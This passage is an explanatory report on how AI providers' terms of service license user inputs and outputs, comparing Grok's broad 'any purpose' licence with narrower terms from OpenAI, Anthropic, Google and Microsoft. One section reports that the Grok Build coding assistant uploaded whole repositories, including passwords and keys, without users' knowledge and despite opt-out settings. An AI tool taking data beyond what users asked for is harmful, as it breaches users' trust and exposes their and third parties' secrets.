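# Licences over User Content in the Terms of AI Services

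## What a licence clause over user content does

Terms of service are the standard contract that a company sets for everyone who uses its online service. In the terms of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, some clauses deal with *user content*, which covers both the *input* (the prompts, files and code that a person gives the service) and the *output* (the text, code or images that the service generates in reply). Providers generally leave ownership of this material with the user and take a *licence* over it, which is permission to use something that another person still owns.

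These licences vary widely in breadth. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) give the company, which runs Grok, an irrevocable and perpetual right to use what people submit "for any purpose". OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow the company to use a customer's content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies.

An ordinary upload is enough to trigger such a clause. Suppose a software developer with a day job has just found a freelance client. She drafts a contract, uploads it to an assistant with a folder of code, and asks the assistant to make the contract's technical schedule match what the code does. A minute later she has a revised contract.

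### Who holds what before any terms apply

The developer owns the copyright in the sentences she wrote herself. It became hers as soon as she saved the file, as Judge Duncan explained in *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems, Inc. v. American Home Realty Network, Inc.* (2013). In the United States, she would have to register it only before suing over it. Copyright is a bundle of exclusive rights, including the right to copy the work, and she may give these away separately.

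Ownership of the code in her folder is more mixed. She owns the few scripts she wrote in her own evenings. Her employer owns a module she wrote at work, because under the statute in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, the employer counts as the author of what an employee writes as part of the job, unless the two have signed an agreement to the contrary. An open-source library belongs to the programmers who wrote it, who let others use it on conditions. Having these files on her laptop doesn't give her the copyright in them, because US law separates ownership of a copy from ownership of the copyright.

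Other people have interests in the upload that do not depend on authorship. The draft contains the client's name, home address and bank details, which are personal data. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal ground for processing such data, and a copyright licence from the developer does not provide one. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the November 2025 consumer terms of six assistants and found that every provider except the Chinese company DeepSeek explicitly treated inputs and outputs as personal data. The draft also contains a price and a launch date that the developer has promised to keep secret, and the employer's module may be a trade secret. Her duties of secrecy apply regardless of the assistant's terms, and she may already have broken one by uploading the files.

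### Why a provider needs permission at all

To revise the contract, a provider must do things that copyright law reserves to the owner. The upload puts a copy on the provider's servers. The software then copies the text into the memory of the machines that run the model, and usually stores it again in the developer's chat history. The model produces an altered version, and US law counts a work of editorial revisions as a "derivative work", which only the owner may make or authorise (govinfo, *Title 17—Copyrights*). The service then shows the result on her screen. A licence makes all of this lawful. *Divisibility and Ownership* (2013), in a discussion of copyright, quotes a New York court's 1896 description of a licence over land as "merely a permission to do an act" that would otherwise be a trespass.

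The provider would probably have permission to copy a user's content to fulfil a request even without a licence clause. Someone who uploads a file and asks for a revision plainly agrees to the copying needed to revise it, and US law does not require a signed writing for non-exclusive licences, as it does for transfers of copyright. The clause matters mainly for uses that the request does not settle, such as keeping the file after the chat ends, letting staff read it, training a model on it, or publishing it.

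Contracts with institutions are good evidence that an AI service needs few rights over user content to operate. In its *K12 Terms* for schools, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclaims any rights it receives to the customer's content, and Claude can still process a school's files. A provider that takes much broader rights from consumers may have other reasons, such as features that publish users' work or products it has yet to design, but technical necessity is a weak justification.

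### The clause, word by word

Character.AI, a service on which people build fictional characters and chat with them, puts nearly all the usual licensing terms in one sentence. According to *Character.ai Terms of Service*, a copy archived online by ConductAtlas, users grant "a nonexclusive, worldwide, royalty-free, fully paid up, transferable, sublicensable, perpetual, irrevocable license" over their characters and the content these generate, "for any purpose". If the developer's assistant took the same licence over her draft contract, its provider could use the contract for any purpose, indefinitely, and let others use it too.

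Because the licence is *non-exclusive*, the developer can keep using the draft, license it to others and sell the copyright. The provider gets no property in it. Benavides (2008), in *Nano-Proprietary Inc v. Canon Inc*, a patent case, adopted the standard definition that such a licence only protects its holder from an infringement claim. An exclusive licence would shut out everyone else, including the developer, and US law treats it as a transfer of ownership that needs her signature. SpaceXSI's consumer clause lacks the word "non-exclusive", but a court would most likely still read the licence as non-exclusive, since the same section leaves ownership with the user and doesn't bar the user from licensing the content to others.

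Under the US statute, though, even a non-exclusive licence prevails over a later sale of the copyright if the owner granted it in a signed writing. If the developer sells her scripts to the client next year, the provider's licence may still cover them.

*Worldwide* matters because copyright is national. The developer holds an American copyright, a German one, an Irish one and so on, and a worldwide licence covers them all. With a licence for the United States alone, the provider could not lawfully keep a copy in a Dublin data centre. *Royalty-free* and *fully paid up* mean that the provider never has to pay for the licence. If the company built a product out of users' contracts and her payment clause became its most popular template, she would have no claim to a share, though without those words she could at least argue for a fee.

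A *transferable* or *sublicensable* licence allows the provider to let other companies use the content. In a transfer, the provider gives up its permission to a new holder, typically the buyer of the business. In a sublicence, the provider keeps its permission and extends it to an affiliate, a contractor or a customer for data. Terms that don't mention transfer favour the user in the United States, where, as *Divisibility and Ownership* notes with reference to the 2002 decision in *Gardner v. Nike*, a copyright licence is presumed non-transferable unless the licensor consents. SpaceXSI takes a transferable licence and also reserves the right to assign the whole agreement "without restriction", while forbidding the user to assign it at all.

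The *Nano-Proprietary* case shows what can happen when a licence leaves out the right to sublicense. Canon paid a lump sum of $5,555,555.55 for a licence to Nano-Proprietary's patents on display technology, "without the right to sublicense", and then used the patents in a joint venture with Toshiba. The trial court found that Canon had in effect sublicensed them, so Nano-Proprietary could end the licence.

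The Fifth Circuit held on appeal that, even assuming Canon had broken the agreement, Nano-Proprietary could not terminate the licence, because the contract also contained the word *irrevocable*. Nano-Proprietary could still sue for whatever other relief was available. Ten years later Higginbotham (2018), in *In the Matter of Provider Meds, L.L.C*, explained how the word differs from *perpetual*. The owner may not revoke a perpetual licence at will, but only an irrevocable licence also rules out revocation for any other reason, including a breach by the other side. *Term, Termination and Breach*, a textbook chapter by Contreras (2022), also distinguishes perpetual, irrevocable and fixed-term licences.

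A *perpetual* licence continues after the developer closes her account. Without that word, she could argue that the provider may use her draft only while she uses the service. An *irrevocable* licence is one she cannot withdraw, even if the provider publishes a draft it had promised to keep private. In that case she could only claim compensation.

It is unclear how far these rulings apply to a licence that a consumer grants with a click. Both concerned patent licences that companies had negotiated, and in *Nano-Proprietary* the judges acknowledged that leading treatises disagree on whether an irrevocable licence survives a breach. The rulings are particularly relevant to Grok, because SpaceXSI's terms specify Texas law and Texas courts, and the Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas. Higginbotham observed that Texas law "disfavors" perpetual contracts but usually accepts one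 with a definite endpoint. In *Provider Meds* that endpoint was the patent's expiry, and for user content it could presumably be the expiry of copyright.

American copyright law also overrides the word "irrevocable", but only after decades. An author may end a licence, exclusive or not, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary", during a five-year window that normally opens thirty-five years after the grant. Where the licence includes the right to publish, as SpaceXSI's does, the window opens thirty-five years after publication or forty years after the grant, whichever comes first. A developer who accepted the terms in December 2026 could therefore end the licence from some point between 2061 and 2066, if she gave at least two years' notice, which is too late to be of practical use for a draft contract. The right does not cover works made for hire, and the provider could keep using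 derivative works it had already made.

The *purpose limit*, or its absence, usually has more effect than any of the adjectives. With "for any purpose", the company could train models on the contract, sell it in a dataset or reproduce it in an advertisement, and the developer could not object on copyright grounds, though privacy law might still prevent these uses. The company's own enterprise contract of August 2026, when it was called xAI, is narrower. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a licence that is also worldwide, irrevocable and transferable, but the customer grants it "in order to" achieve listed aims, beginning with providing the services. Permission to process a contract in order to revise it is modest, even if irrevocable. OpenAI goes further in its business terms and promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services.

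Companies use the opposite terms in the licences they grant to others. SpaceXSI lets people run its mobile app under a licence that is "limited, non-transferable, and freely revocable". X, the social network in the same corporate group, lets outside programmers use its posts only for listed purposes, under a licence that X may revoke and that they may not transfer or sublicense.

### Licence and assignment

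An *assignment* transfers ownership. The Digital Media Law Project's *Understanding the Difference Between a Transfer and a License* compares it to selling personal property. The new owner may use the right, let others use it and sue infringers, while the old owner gives up all claim to it. If the developer had assigned her draft to the provider, she would need the provider's permission to reuse it for her next client.

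A click can also be enough to transfer copyright. Metropolitan Regional Information Systems, which ran a database of property listings for estate agents, made it a term of use that every photograph an agent uploaded became its "exclusive property". Agents clicked a button to agree, and got back a non-exclusive licence to show the listings on their own websites. When a rival site copied the photographs, the database company sued as their owner. The rival replied that a click could not transfer copyright, because copyright law requires a signed writing. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in the database company's favour. The Digital Media Licensing Association's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Registration of Database Collection of Photographs* explains that the click counted as both written and signed under the federal law on electronic signatures. The law firm Proskauer, in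 *Staving Off Scrapers of User Generated Content with Electronic Copyright Transfers* (2013), judged the technique legal but perhaps not practical. A service that depends on goodwill would have reason to hesitate before taking ownership of its users' photographs.

AI providers have mostly taken assignments only of peripheral material. SpaceXSI takes ownership of usage data and feedback, so if the developer suggests that Grok should number contract clauses automatically, the company owns the suggestion. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI may use feedback without paying for it but does not claim to own it. For outputs, the provider assigns its rights to the user. Anthropic assigns to its consumers all its right, title and interest "if any" in what Claude generates, with the qualifier included because machine-generated text may carry no copyright. The developer therefore holds the rights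 in her own sentences in the revised contract, and whatever rights Anthropic had in the new ones.

### Licensing what one does not own

Nobody can license a right they do not hold, and the developer holds the rights to only part of what she uploaded. Her click gives the provider no rights in her employer's module unless she had authority to act for the employer. Providers address this with a *warranty*, a contractual promise that something is true. Users of SpaceXSI's service promise that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to provide their input, and Anthropic and OpenAI ask consumers for nearly the same promise.

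The warranty cannot bind the employer, who agreed to nothing, but it can shift the cost of a claim to the developer. If the company prints part of the module in a public demonstration and the employer sues for infringement, the company has no valid licence to rely on, but it can claim against the developer for breaking her promise. SpaceXSI adds an *indemnity*, which requires the user to cover its losses and legal fees from claims over her input. It generally caps its own liability to her at $100 or what she has paid, whichever is greater. It drops the indemnity for European users.

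All six providers that Pandit and colleagues studied made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for either. The researchers concede that a generous reader could find this fair for inputs, since the user alone chooses them. They object more strongly to the rule on outputs, because the company builds the model and adds its own hidden instructions to every request, while a user who gets an infringing answer can do little except reword the question. If the revised contract closely matched a law firm's copyrighted form, the developer would be responsible under all six sets of terms.

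### How the terms become binding

The developer agreed to these terms when she clicked a button while opening her account. Some companies, including SpaceXSI, also treat using the service as agreement. American courts enforce agreements made by clicking more readily, because a click shows that the person knew there were terms. Where a company relies on use alone, the courts look closely at how visible the notice was. Whether the person read the terms makes little difference. Hardly anyone does, and Pandit and colleagues cite an earlier study that called uninformed acceptance "the biggest lie on the Internet". SpaceXSI also treats continued use after a change in the terms as acceptance of the new version, though in Europe a consumer can still challenge a standard clause as unfair after accepting it.

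SpaceXSI and OpenAI both state that their privacy policies are not part of their terms. The user is therefore bound by contract to the rights she grants, but she may have to rely on privacy or consumer law to hold the company to what its policy says about handling her data.

Business customers sign a separate contract, usually with a narrower licence. A firm that sends client files to an assistant owes duties to those clients, and its lawyers will refuse a clause that puts it in breach of them. If the files contain personal data, the GDPR also obliges the firm to bind its supplier to act only on the firm's instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a licence for "any purpose". Consumers have no such leverage. Pandit and colleagues found that the six providers offered free and paying users the same terms, which weakens the argument that consumers grant the broader licence in exchange for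 a free service.

The contract that applies can depend on which account the user logs in with. SpaceXSI may link an account that uses a work email address to the employer's enterprise subscription, where the employer's administrator can monitor and control it. If the developer uploads the module from her personal account, she purports to grant the rights set out in the consumer terms over code that is not hers, under a contract her employer has never seen.

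## Grok: a perpetual licence for any purpose, and the uploaded code repositories

If the developer's personal account is with Grok, her contract is with the company that Elon Musk founded as xAI. Musk folded it into SpaceX in February 2026 and rebranded it as SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. Its current consumer terms, last updated on 27 October 2026, use the name SpaceXSI. The company revised those terms at least six times after January 2025, removing the purpose limit from the licence and moving disputes to Texas.

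### From listed purposes to "any purpose"

Under the terms of 2 January 2025, users already granted SpaceXSI a perpetual, irrevocable, transferable and sublicensable licence over their inputs and outputs. But the company could use this content only to run the service, to improve its products "and for our other business purposes", and to enforce its terms, obey the law and keep the service safe.

How much this list protected anyone is debatable. "Other business purposes" is a broad phrase, and its examples, such as data analysis and market research, narrow it only if a court takes them to show the kind of purpose the company meant. Still, the developer could have argued that printing her draft contract in an advertisement was nothing like market research. SpaceXSI added a right to aggregate content in February 2025 and left the list of purposes unchanged in April 2025.

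In June 2025 SpaceXSI removed the basis for that argument by allowing use "for any purpose" and keeping the old list only as a set of examples. The company also added a right to "display in public forums" and specified that input could include "code, files, folders, drives". A person who connects a whole drive to Grok may therefore license years of files in one step.

The same revision removed the sentence "you own the Output". Users now "retain" their ownership rights in user content, which is less helpful for outputs because users cannot retain rights they never had. Unlike Anthropic's consumer terms, xAI's do not assign the company's own rights in outputs to users.

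| Version | Content under the licence | Purposes | Ownership of outputs | Disputes (outside Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Inputs and outputs | Listed | User owns them | Arbitration |
| February 2025 | Inputs and outputs | Listed | User owns them | Arbitration, California law |
| June 2025 | Inputs and outputs | Any | User "retains" any rights | Texas courts |
| April 2026 | Inputs and outputs | Any | User "retains" any rights | Texas courts |
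| October 2026 | Inputs, and perhaps outputs | Any | User "retains" any rights | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback |

The April 2026 licence repeats the June 2025 wording. The October revision came in at least two steps, since ConductAtlas also captured a version dated 12 October, which already had the new company name and the arbitration fallback.

### Whether the licence still covers outputs

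Until October 2026 the licence plainly covered outputs, because users granted rights over "your User Content", which SpaceXSI defined as inputs and outputs together. The October clause starts with inputs alone. A user who chooses to "submit, create, generate, record, post, or display Inputs" gives SpaceXSI the right to copy, publish and distribute "such Content" for any purpose. Later in the same sentence, the user grants a separate right to aggregate "your User Content", also for any purpose. The document defines "User Content" but not "Content".

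Read literally, "such Content" means the inputs just mentioned. If the drafters had meant both inputs and outputs, they could have used their defined term for the two, which appears a few words later. They also changed "Content" to "User Content" in the clause on disputes, which suggests that they were choosing the word carefully.

The company has arguments for a broader reading. "Generate" describes outputs more naturally than inputs. The next paragraph of the terms gives the company "the same rights" over faces and voices in user content "as described above", which makes good sense only if those rights cover all user content. In early 2025, the company also defined "Content" as inputs and outputs together, so the word could be left over from that version.

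The clause looks partly borrowed from X's licence. The October text adds the verbs "process", "adapt" and "transmit", which all appear in X's licence as reproduced in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. It also lists "distribute" twice, which could be the result of merging two clauses. X's contract defines "Content", and since January 2026 the definition has included prompts and outputs.

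A court would read the contract as a whole and might therefore side with the company. If it still found the words ambiguous, it could interpret them against the company that wrote them, as EU consumer law requires when an individual consumer sues. The better reading is probably that the main grant covers only inputs, but that reading is not safe to rely on.

The answer makes little difference for the developer's revised contract. The sentences she wrote were part of her input, so the licence covers them wherever they reappear, including in Grok's revision. The sentences Grok added may not be protected by copyright, in which case the company needs no licence to reuse them. If she pastes the revision back into the chat, it becomes an input anyway.

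### Faces, voices and "anything referenced therein"

In October SpaceXSI also added a grant over "a person's image, likeness, voice, or other similar attributes". Copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, while the right to control the commercial use of a face generally belongs to the person shown. With the copyright licence alone, the company could have copied a user's selfie but might have needed further consent to put it in an advertisement. With the new paragraph, the company seeks that consent in advance, again for any purpose.

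The grant extends to any person who appears in the content, and the user warrants that she has obtained every necessary consent. If the developer uploads a photograph of her client, accepting the terms cannot give away his rights in his own likeness, but it can make her liable for having promised that he agreed. In one dispute over likeness, four people who say that Grok generated sexualised images of them without consent are suing in San José. KQED reported that the company wants to move the case to Texas.

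The October licence also covers "anything referenced therein", a phrase absent from the April text. If the developer gives Grok the address of an invoicing script in her private repository, the company could argue that she has licensed the script without uploading it. A court might well reject such a broad reading, and a licence gives no right to enter the repository and fetch the file. But people who use coding tools refer to files by name all the time, so the phrase could cover many of their files.

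### Training, deletion and usage data

Some promises in the same document limit the licence. Logged-in users can select whether they want SpaceXSI to use their content to improve its products and train its models. The company doesn't explicitly say it will honour the choice, but a court would almost certainly read the sentence that way, because a setting with no effect would be pointless. The choice restricts only product improvement and training, so a user who opts out still grants the right to publish her content, pass it to other companies and use it for other business purposes.

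People who use Grok without logging in have no such setting. Where the law permits, they grant "full rights" to use whatever they provide to the service or obtain from it, including outputs, for product development and training.

The promise to delete may protect users more than the setting does. When a user asks the company to delete content, or uses the Private Chat mode, the company queues it for deletion, which may take up to 30 days, "except as required by law". The perpetual licence survives in theory, but the company can't use a file it no longer has. The company does not mention copies it has already published or passed on, or models it has already trained, so a deletion request may come too late to prevent those uses.

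Under this clause, users can ask the company to delete user content but not *usage data*, which covers technical and "related" information about a person's use of the service and her computer. The company owns usage data outright. In early 2025 SpaceXSI could share it with third parties only in de-identified or aggregated form, but it dropped that restriction in June 2025. The boundary with user content isn't always obvious. The text of a program is input, but the company could argue that a list of the file names and sizes on the developer's laptop is usage data.

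Staff may read user content to improve features, investigate misuse and meet legal duties. In April 2026 SpaceXSI confined this access to "a limited number of our authorized personnel". The October version omits "a limited number of".

### Suing in Texas or in Ireland

Outside Europe, SpaceXSI requires a user who thinks it has exceeded the licence to sue only in the federal or state courts of two Texas counties, Tarrant and Wichita, and to waive class actions. If a court refuses to enforce that choice of courts, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, who could award the developer money but may not grant injunctions, such as an order to take her contract off a website.

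The licence has no end date, but she must also bring any federal claim, such as one for copyright infringement, within a year of the event. The copyright statute would otherwise give her three years. Damages under the company's low liability cap would rarely cover the cost of the case. Since October the cap has not applied to wilful misconduct or gross negligence, an exception the April version lacked.

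The Europe Specific Terms, which apply to people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, soften several of these rules. The company accepts liability to European consumers for foreseeable loss and for its own breaches of the terms. These consumers may also withdraw from the contract within 14 days of entering it and have their subscription refunded.

The Europe Specific Terms do not change the licence. They cover matters such as the order process and contact points for EU regulators, but do not mention the rights users grant, and the paragraph on withdrawal deals only with refunds. A German user therefore grants the same perpetual licence as a Texan one, and any limit on it would have to come from consumer or privacy law.

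The April 2026 terms allowed Europeans to sue in their home courts. The October version replaces Texas law with Irish law and requires them to sue in Ireland, whose data protection regulator went to court in 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. The company reserves the right to sue them where they live. The choices of law and court apply only "to the extent permitted by law", and EU rules generally allow consumers to sue where they live, so the Irish clause may have little effect on EU consumers who know this.

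### The enterprise contract and Grok on X

The company's licence over business customers' content is much narrower. Under the enterprise terms of 27 October 2026, SpaceXSI may process content "as reasonably necessary" to provide the service, to deal with fraud, security risks and breaches of contract, and to run safety or compliance operations. The terms make the licence irrevocable but do not call it "perpetual" or "sublicensable", and they give the company no right to publish the content. The company assigns its rights in outputs to the customer.

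By default, the company automatically deletes a business customer's content within 30 days of the end of a session. For customers who choose *zero data retention*, it deletes content as soon as the response arrives, or within an hour at most. The company also promises not to train models on business content, "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". An administrator who leaves the wrong setting on may therefore allow training on that content.

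X's own terms apply to people who use Grok inside X. Since 15 January 2026 those terms have counted prompts and outputs as content, so the question about outputs in the consumer terms doesn't arise there. CryptoSlate reported that X takes a worldwide, royalty-free and sublicensable licence for any purpose, including training AI models, and treats access to the service as "sufficient compensation". The licence terms it reported don't include the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable". The same question to Grok can therefore fall under two quite different licences, depending on which app the user types it in.

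Logging in to Grok with an X account links the two. Until October, users could choose whether to import their X history. They now agree that SpaceXSI may import it, subject to disclosures, including posts they can view from protected accounts. The people who wrote those posts shared them with approved followers, and Grok users have no right to license them.

### What Grok Build sent

*Grok Build* is the company's coding assistant. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and users normally start it inside a project folder. Many such folders are Git *repositories*, which keep every past version of the project as well as the current files, so a password deleted last year is usually still in the history.

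*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, July 2026) presents a security researcher's recording of the tool's network traffic. The researcher ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login and routed its traffic through a program that decrypted each request and logged its destination, its size and the server's reply. Some test files contained unique marker phrases, so the researcher could match captured text to the file it came from.

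Grok Build sent data through two separate channels. One carried the conversation with the model, including the files the model opened. The other went to a Google Cloud storage bucket called "grok-code-session-traces", whose name appeared in both Grok Build's code and a file the program prepared for upload.

To compare the channels, cereblab made a 12 GB repository of random files that the model never read. The conversation came to 192 KB, while the storage channel moved 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, in 73 chunks of roughly 75 MB. The server accepted every chunk. The researcher stopped recording while the upload was still running, so it's unclear whether all 12 GB would have been uploaded. The test shows that the upload had little to do with the model's work, as chunks kept uploading even after the free quota ran out and the server refused further model requests.

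Random data can show the scale of an upload but not whether it includes particular files. In another test, cereblab planted a marked file in a real project with 47 files and told the assistant to reply "OK" and open nothing. Grok Build still uploaded the project as a *git bundle*, a single file that contains a whole repository. The researcher unpacked the captured bundle and found the marked file, word for word, along with the repository's full history. A second project gave the same result.

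The researcher had turned off "Improve the model", the setting consumers use to opt out of training, but the server's settings still listed uploads as enabled. The opt-out controlled what the company could do with the code after upload and did not affect whether the code was uploaded.

In another test, Grok Build read a file containing a fake password and a fake access key. It included both, unmasked, in what it sent to the model and in an archive for the storage service.

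The evidence for transmission and storage is strong. cereblab published the logs and the captured files with instructions for repeating the tests, and retracted an earlier conclusion that the large uploads had failed. Two other users told The Stack, for *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, that they had seen what they believed were private repositories in their logs. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quoted a user who had started the tool in his home directory and watched it upload his SSH keys, password database and photographs.

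The researcher cereblab found no proof that the company trained models on the code, and did not test files that a project tells Git to ignore. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that cereblab also does not claim that staff read the code.

Coding assistants do not need to upload whole repositories. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle, though both send the files they open. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage quota cut short the more realistic test. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code.

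### The fix and the promise to delete

The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News reported that cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no storage traffic. The server now returned a setting that disabled codebase uploads, and another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same setting on his account. Since users had installed no update, the company must have made the change on its servers and could have reversed it the same way. A separate analysis found the upload code still in version 0.2.99.

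The company then acknowledged part of the problem in a statement quoted by Willison. It said that during the early beta it had kept data by default for users without zero data retention, and that it had switched this off for everyone from 12 July. It also said that it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. This needn't contradict cereblab's finding, because the "Improve the model" setting never controlled uploads. The company told consumers to use the "/privacy" command instead, but cereblab tested it and found that it controlled how long the company kept data and did not stop data from being sent.

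The company also published the tool's source code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload functions. They appeared to be disabled, and one returned a fixed error. Because the company did not include earlier versions of the code, outsiders could not trace how the feature had developed.

Musk promised that all the data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted", according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which noted that customers had no clear way to check this. cereblab described the deletion as unconfirmed on 14 July, and no outside auditor is known to have confirmed it since. CyberInsider reported that the company had not disclosed how many users the uploads affected, how long it had kept the data or whether it would notify anyone.

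A user would also struggle to enforce the promise in Musk's post as part of the contract, because the consumer terms exclude "any statements or comments" between users and the company's representatives. A regulator could still treat a broken public promise as deceptive. A user who asks for deletion under the terms has a firmer basis for a claim.

### What the licence would have allowed

The April 2026 terms, the last known version before the uploads became public, gave the company rights over input that a user "may provide", including code, files, folders and drives. Whether the licence covered the repositories depends on whether their owners had provided them.

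The company could argue that users provided the repositories, because a user chooses the folder in which to start Grok Build and the list in the terms includes "folders". But the users had asked for help with code, not for anyone to store their archives. cereblab had told the assistant to open nothing, and found no mention of the upload in the installation and quickstart materials. A court could reasonably hold that people do not provide what a program takes without telling them. The October wording makes this argument easier, because the grant now depends on "choosing to submit" an input.

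If the licence did apply, the company could have kept the developer's evening scripts indefinitely, published them, built a competing product from them or let another firm do so. It could have done the same with early versions she had deleted, because they were still in the Git history. With "Improve the model" switched on, it could also have trained Grok on them. Copying 5 GiB to answer a request that needed 192 KB would not have exceeded the licence, because a licence for any purpose does not require the copying to be necessary.

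A business customer would have been in a stronger position because the enterprise clause, as captured on 12 July in ConductAtlas' *License to xAI to Use User Content* (2026), limited the licence to listed purposes. If the company had stored such a customer's entire repository, it would have had to explain which of those purposes required it. The company said that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, so this would apply only to businesses without it.

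Deleting the files would not end the licence, because it is perpetual and irrevocable and neither Musk nor the company offered to give it up. If the company later obtained another copy of the same scripts, it could rely on the original licence.

### What the licence could not cover

The licence could not cover files that belonged to someone other than the user. The company therefore had no permission to copy the employer's module, and its copy may have infringed the employer's copyright. The company would also have to follow the conditions of the open-source library's licence, whatever the developer had agreed to.

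Passwords and access keys are short strings of characters with no copyright to license, and permission to copy a file that contains a password is not permission to log in with it. Anyone who logged in that way would risk breaking the laws against unauthorised computer access. Deleting the uploaded data is a limited remedy, because nobody outside the company can be sure who saw the key in the meantime. The Hacker News and Axios advised users to replace any credentials that the tool might have sent.

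The licence would also be no defence to a privacy claim over personal data in the files, such as a customer list in a test database. In a separate privacy case against the company, a proposed class action filed in May 2026 alleges that Grok's website shared users' conversations with Google, Meta and TikTok through tracking code, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*.

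The employer also never accepted the contract's $100 cap, one-year deadline or choice of Texas courts, so it could sue the company for the full value of its loss. If the company then claimed against the developer under her warranty and indemnity, she would answer that she had not provided the module, since Grok Build had taken it without being asked.

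## ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot: permission tied to purposes

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot take narrower rights over prompts than SpaceXSI does. Each lists the purposes it may use a consumer's content for, and none reserves a general right to use it "for any purpose". If the developer had given her draft contract to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have trained a model on it, but probably could not have sold it to a publisher of legal templates.

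OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, apply to consumers in the United States. Google (2026) applies one set of general terms, dated 30 July 2026, to Gemini, Gmail, Drive and its other products. Microsoft (2025) has separate terms for the consumer version of Copilot, which took effect on 24 October 2025. After users noticed a line describing Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", Microsoft promised to revise these terms, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

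| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | User keeps ownership | User keeps ownership | User keeps any rights | Microsoft claims no ownership |
| Outputs | User owns them; OpenAI assigns any rights it has | Anthropic assigns any rights it has, if the user complies with the terms | Google claims no ownership | Microsoft claims no ownership |
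| Wording of the permission | "may use" | "may use" | "license" | "permission to use" |
| Purposes | Provide, maintain, develop and improve services; obey the law; enforce terms; keep services safe | Provide, maintain and improve services; develop other products; train models | Operate and improve services; develop new ones; promote services with publicly shared content | Operate and improve Copilot |
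| Duration | None stated | None stated | As long as intellectual property rights last | None stated |
| Sublicensing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | To other users and contractors | To others working on Microsoft's behalf |
| Training by default | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, with an opt-out and two exceptions to it | Yes, with an activity setting | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Feedback | Any use, unpaid | Any use, unpaid | Google may act on it without obligation | No separate rule |

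### Permission with and without the word "licence"

Of these four documents, only Google's uses the word "licence" for the provider's permission. The label makes little difference, because permission to copy someone's text is a licence whatever the company calls it. The details of the permission matter more. Google lists the acts it may perform, such as storing, translating and reformatting content. It also specifies who may receive a sublicence: other users, where a feature such as photo sharing needs it, and contractors who have signed agreements consistent with the terms.

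OpenAI and Anthropic list the purposes for which they may use content, leaving readers to infer which acts are permitted. Copying the developer's draft to a server clearly helps provide the service, but putting it on a public web page doesn't unless she asked for that. Neither company's terms mention sublicensing, which probably helps users, because American law presumes that a copyright licence isn't transferable without consent. But OpenAI reserves the right to assign its rights under the terms to an affiliate or to a successor to the business, so a company that bought ChatGPT would also acquire the permission, for the same purposes.

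The words "develop" and "improve" in these lists cover products that don't exist yet, and Anthropic makes this explicit by adding the development of "other products and services". Anthropic could, for example, use the developer's draft to build a tool for drafting freelance contracts. The lists would not naturally cover selling the draft as part of a dataset or printing it in an advertisement.

A company can also remove a purpose limit by changing its contract, as Grok's users found in June 2025. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. Google promises reasonable notice in most cases, and tells people who disagree with a change to remove their content and stop using its services. Anthropic treats continued use after a change as agreement.

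European consumers grant much the same permission. Anthropic uses the same clause on training in its terms for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI adds the word "worldwide" to its clause for Europe but gives these users more protection elsewhere in the contract. It applies the law of the place where they live, lets them sue in their local courts, and promises that changes to the terms will apply only "going forward". A developer in Berlin could use that promise to argue that a broader clause adopted next year would not cover what she uploaded this year.

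### How long Google's licence lasts

Google's licence lasts "for as long as your content is protected by intellectual property rights". In the United States, copyright in a person's own writing generally lasts until 70 years after their death. If the developer died in 2070, Google's licence over the wording of her contract would run until the end of 2140, when the copyright would expire and anyone could copy the contract. For practical purposes, the licence is as long as a perpetual one, because it ends only when Google no longer needs it.

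Removing a file doesn't end the licence. Google promises only to stop making the content public within a reasonable time, with exceptions for copies that other people already have and for search results that point to other companies' sites. The terms don't call the licence irrevocable, and they let a user end the relationship by closing her account, so she could argue that the licence ends then too. Google would reply that it set a duration for the licence without mentioning account closure, and a court would probably agree.

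The limits on purpose apply throughout that time. Google may publish or publicly display content only if the user has already made it visible to others, so the licence does not let it publish a private conversation with Gemini. The licence also does not affect privacy rights, and it covers only material protected by intellectual property law. Google's licence lasts about as long as SpaceXSI's but is much narrower, and it poses much less risk to the developer.

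It's less clear which parts of a Gemini chat the licence covers. Google defines "your content" as things a person creates, uploads, submits, stores, sends, receives or shares, and gives Docs, blog posts, emails and holiday itineraries as examples. A prompt is plainly something the user submits. A reply from Gemini is probably something the user creates or receives, though none of the examples resembles one. If copyright doesn't protect the reply, Google needs no licence for it.

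### Microsoft's two agreements

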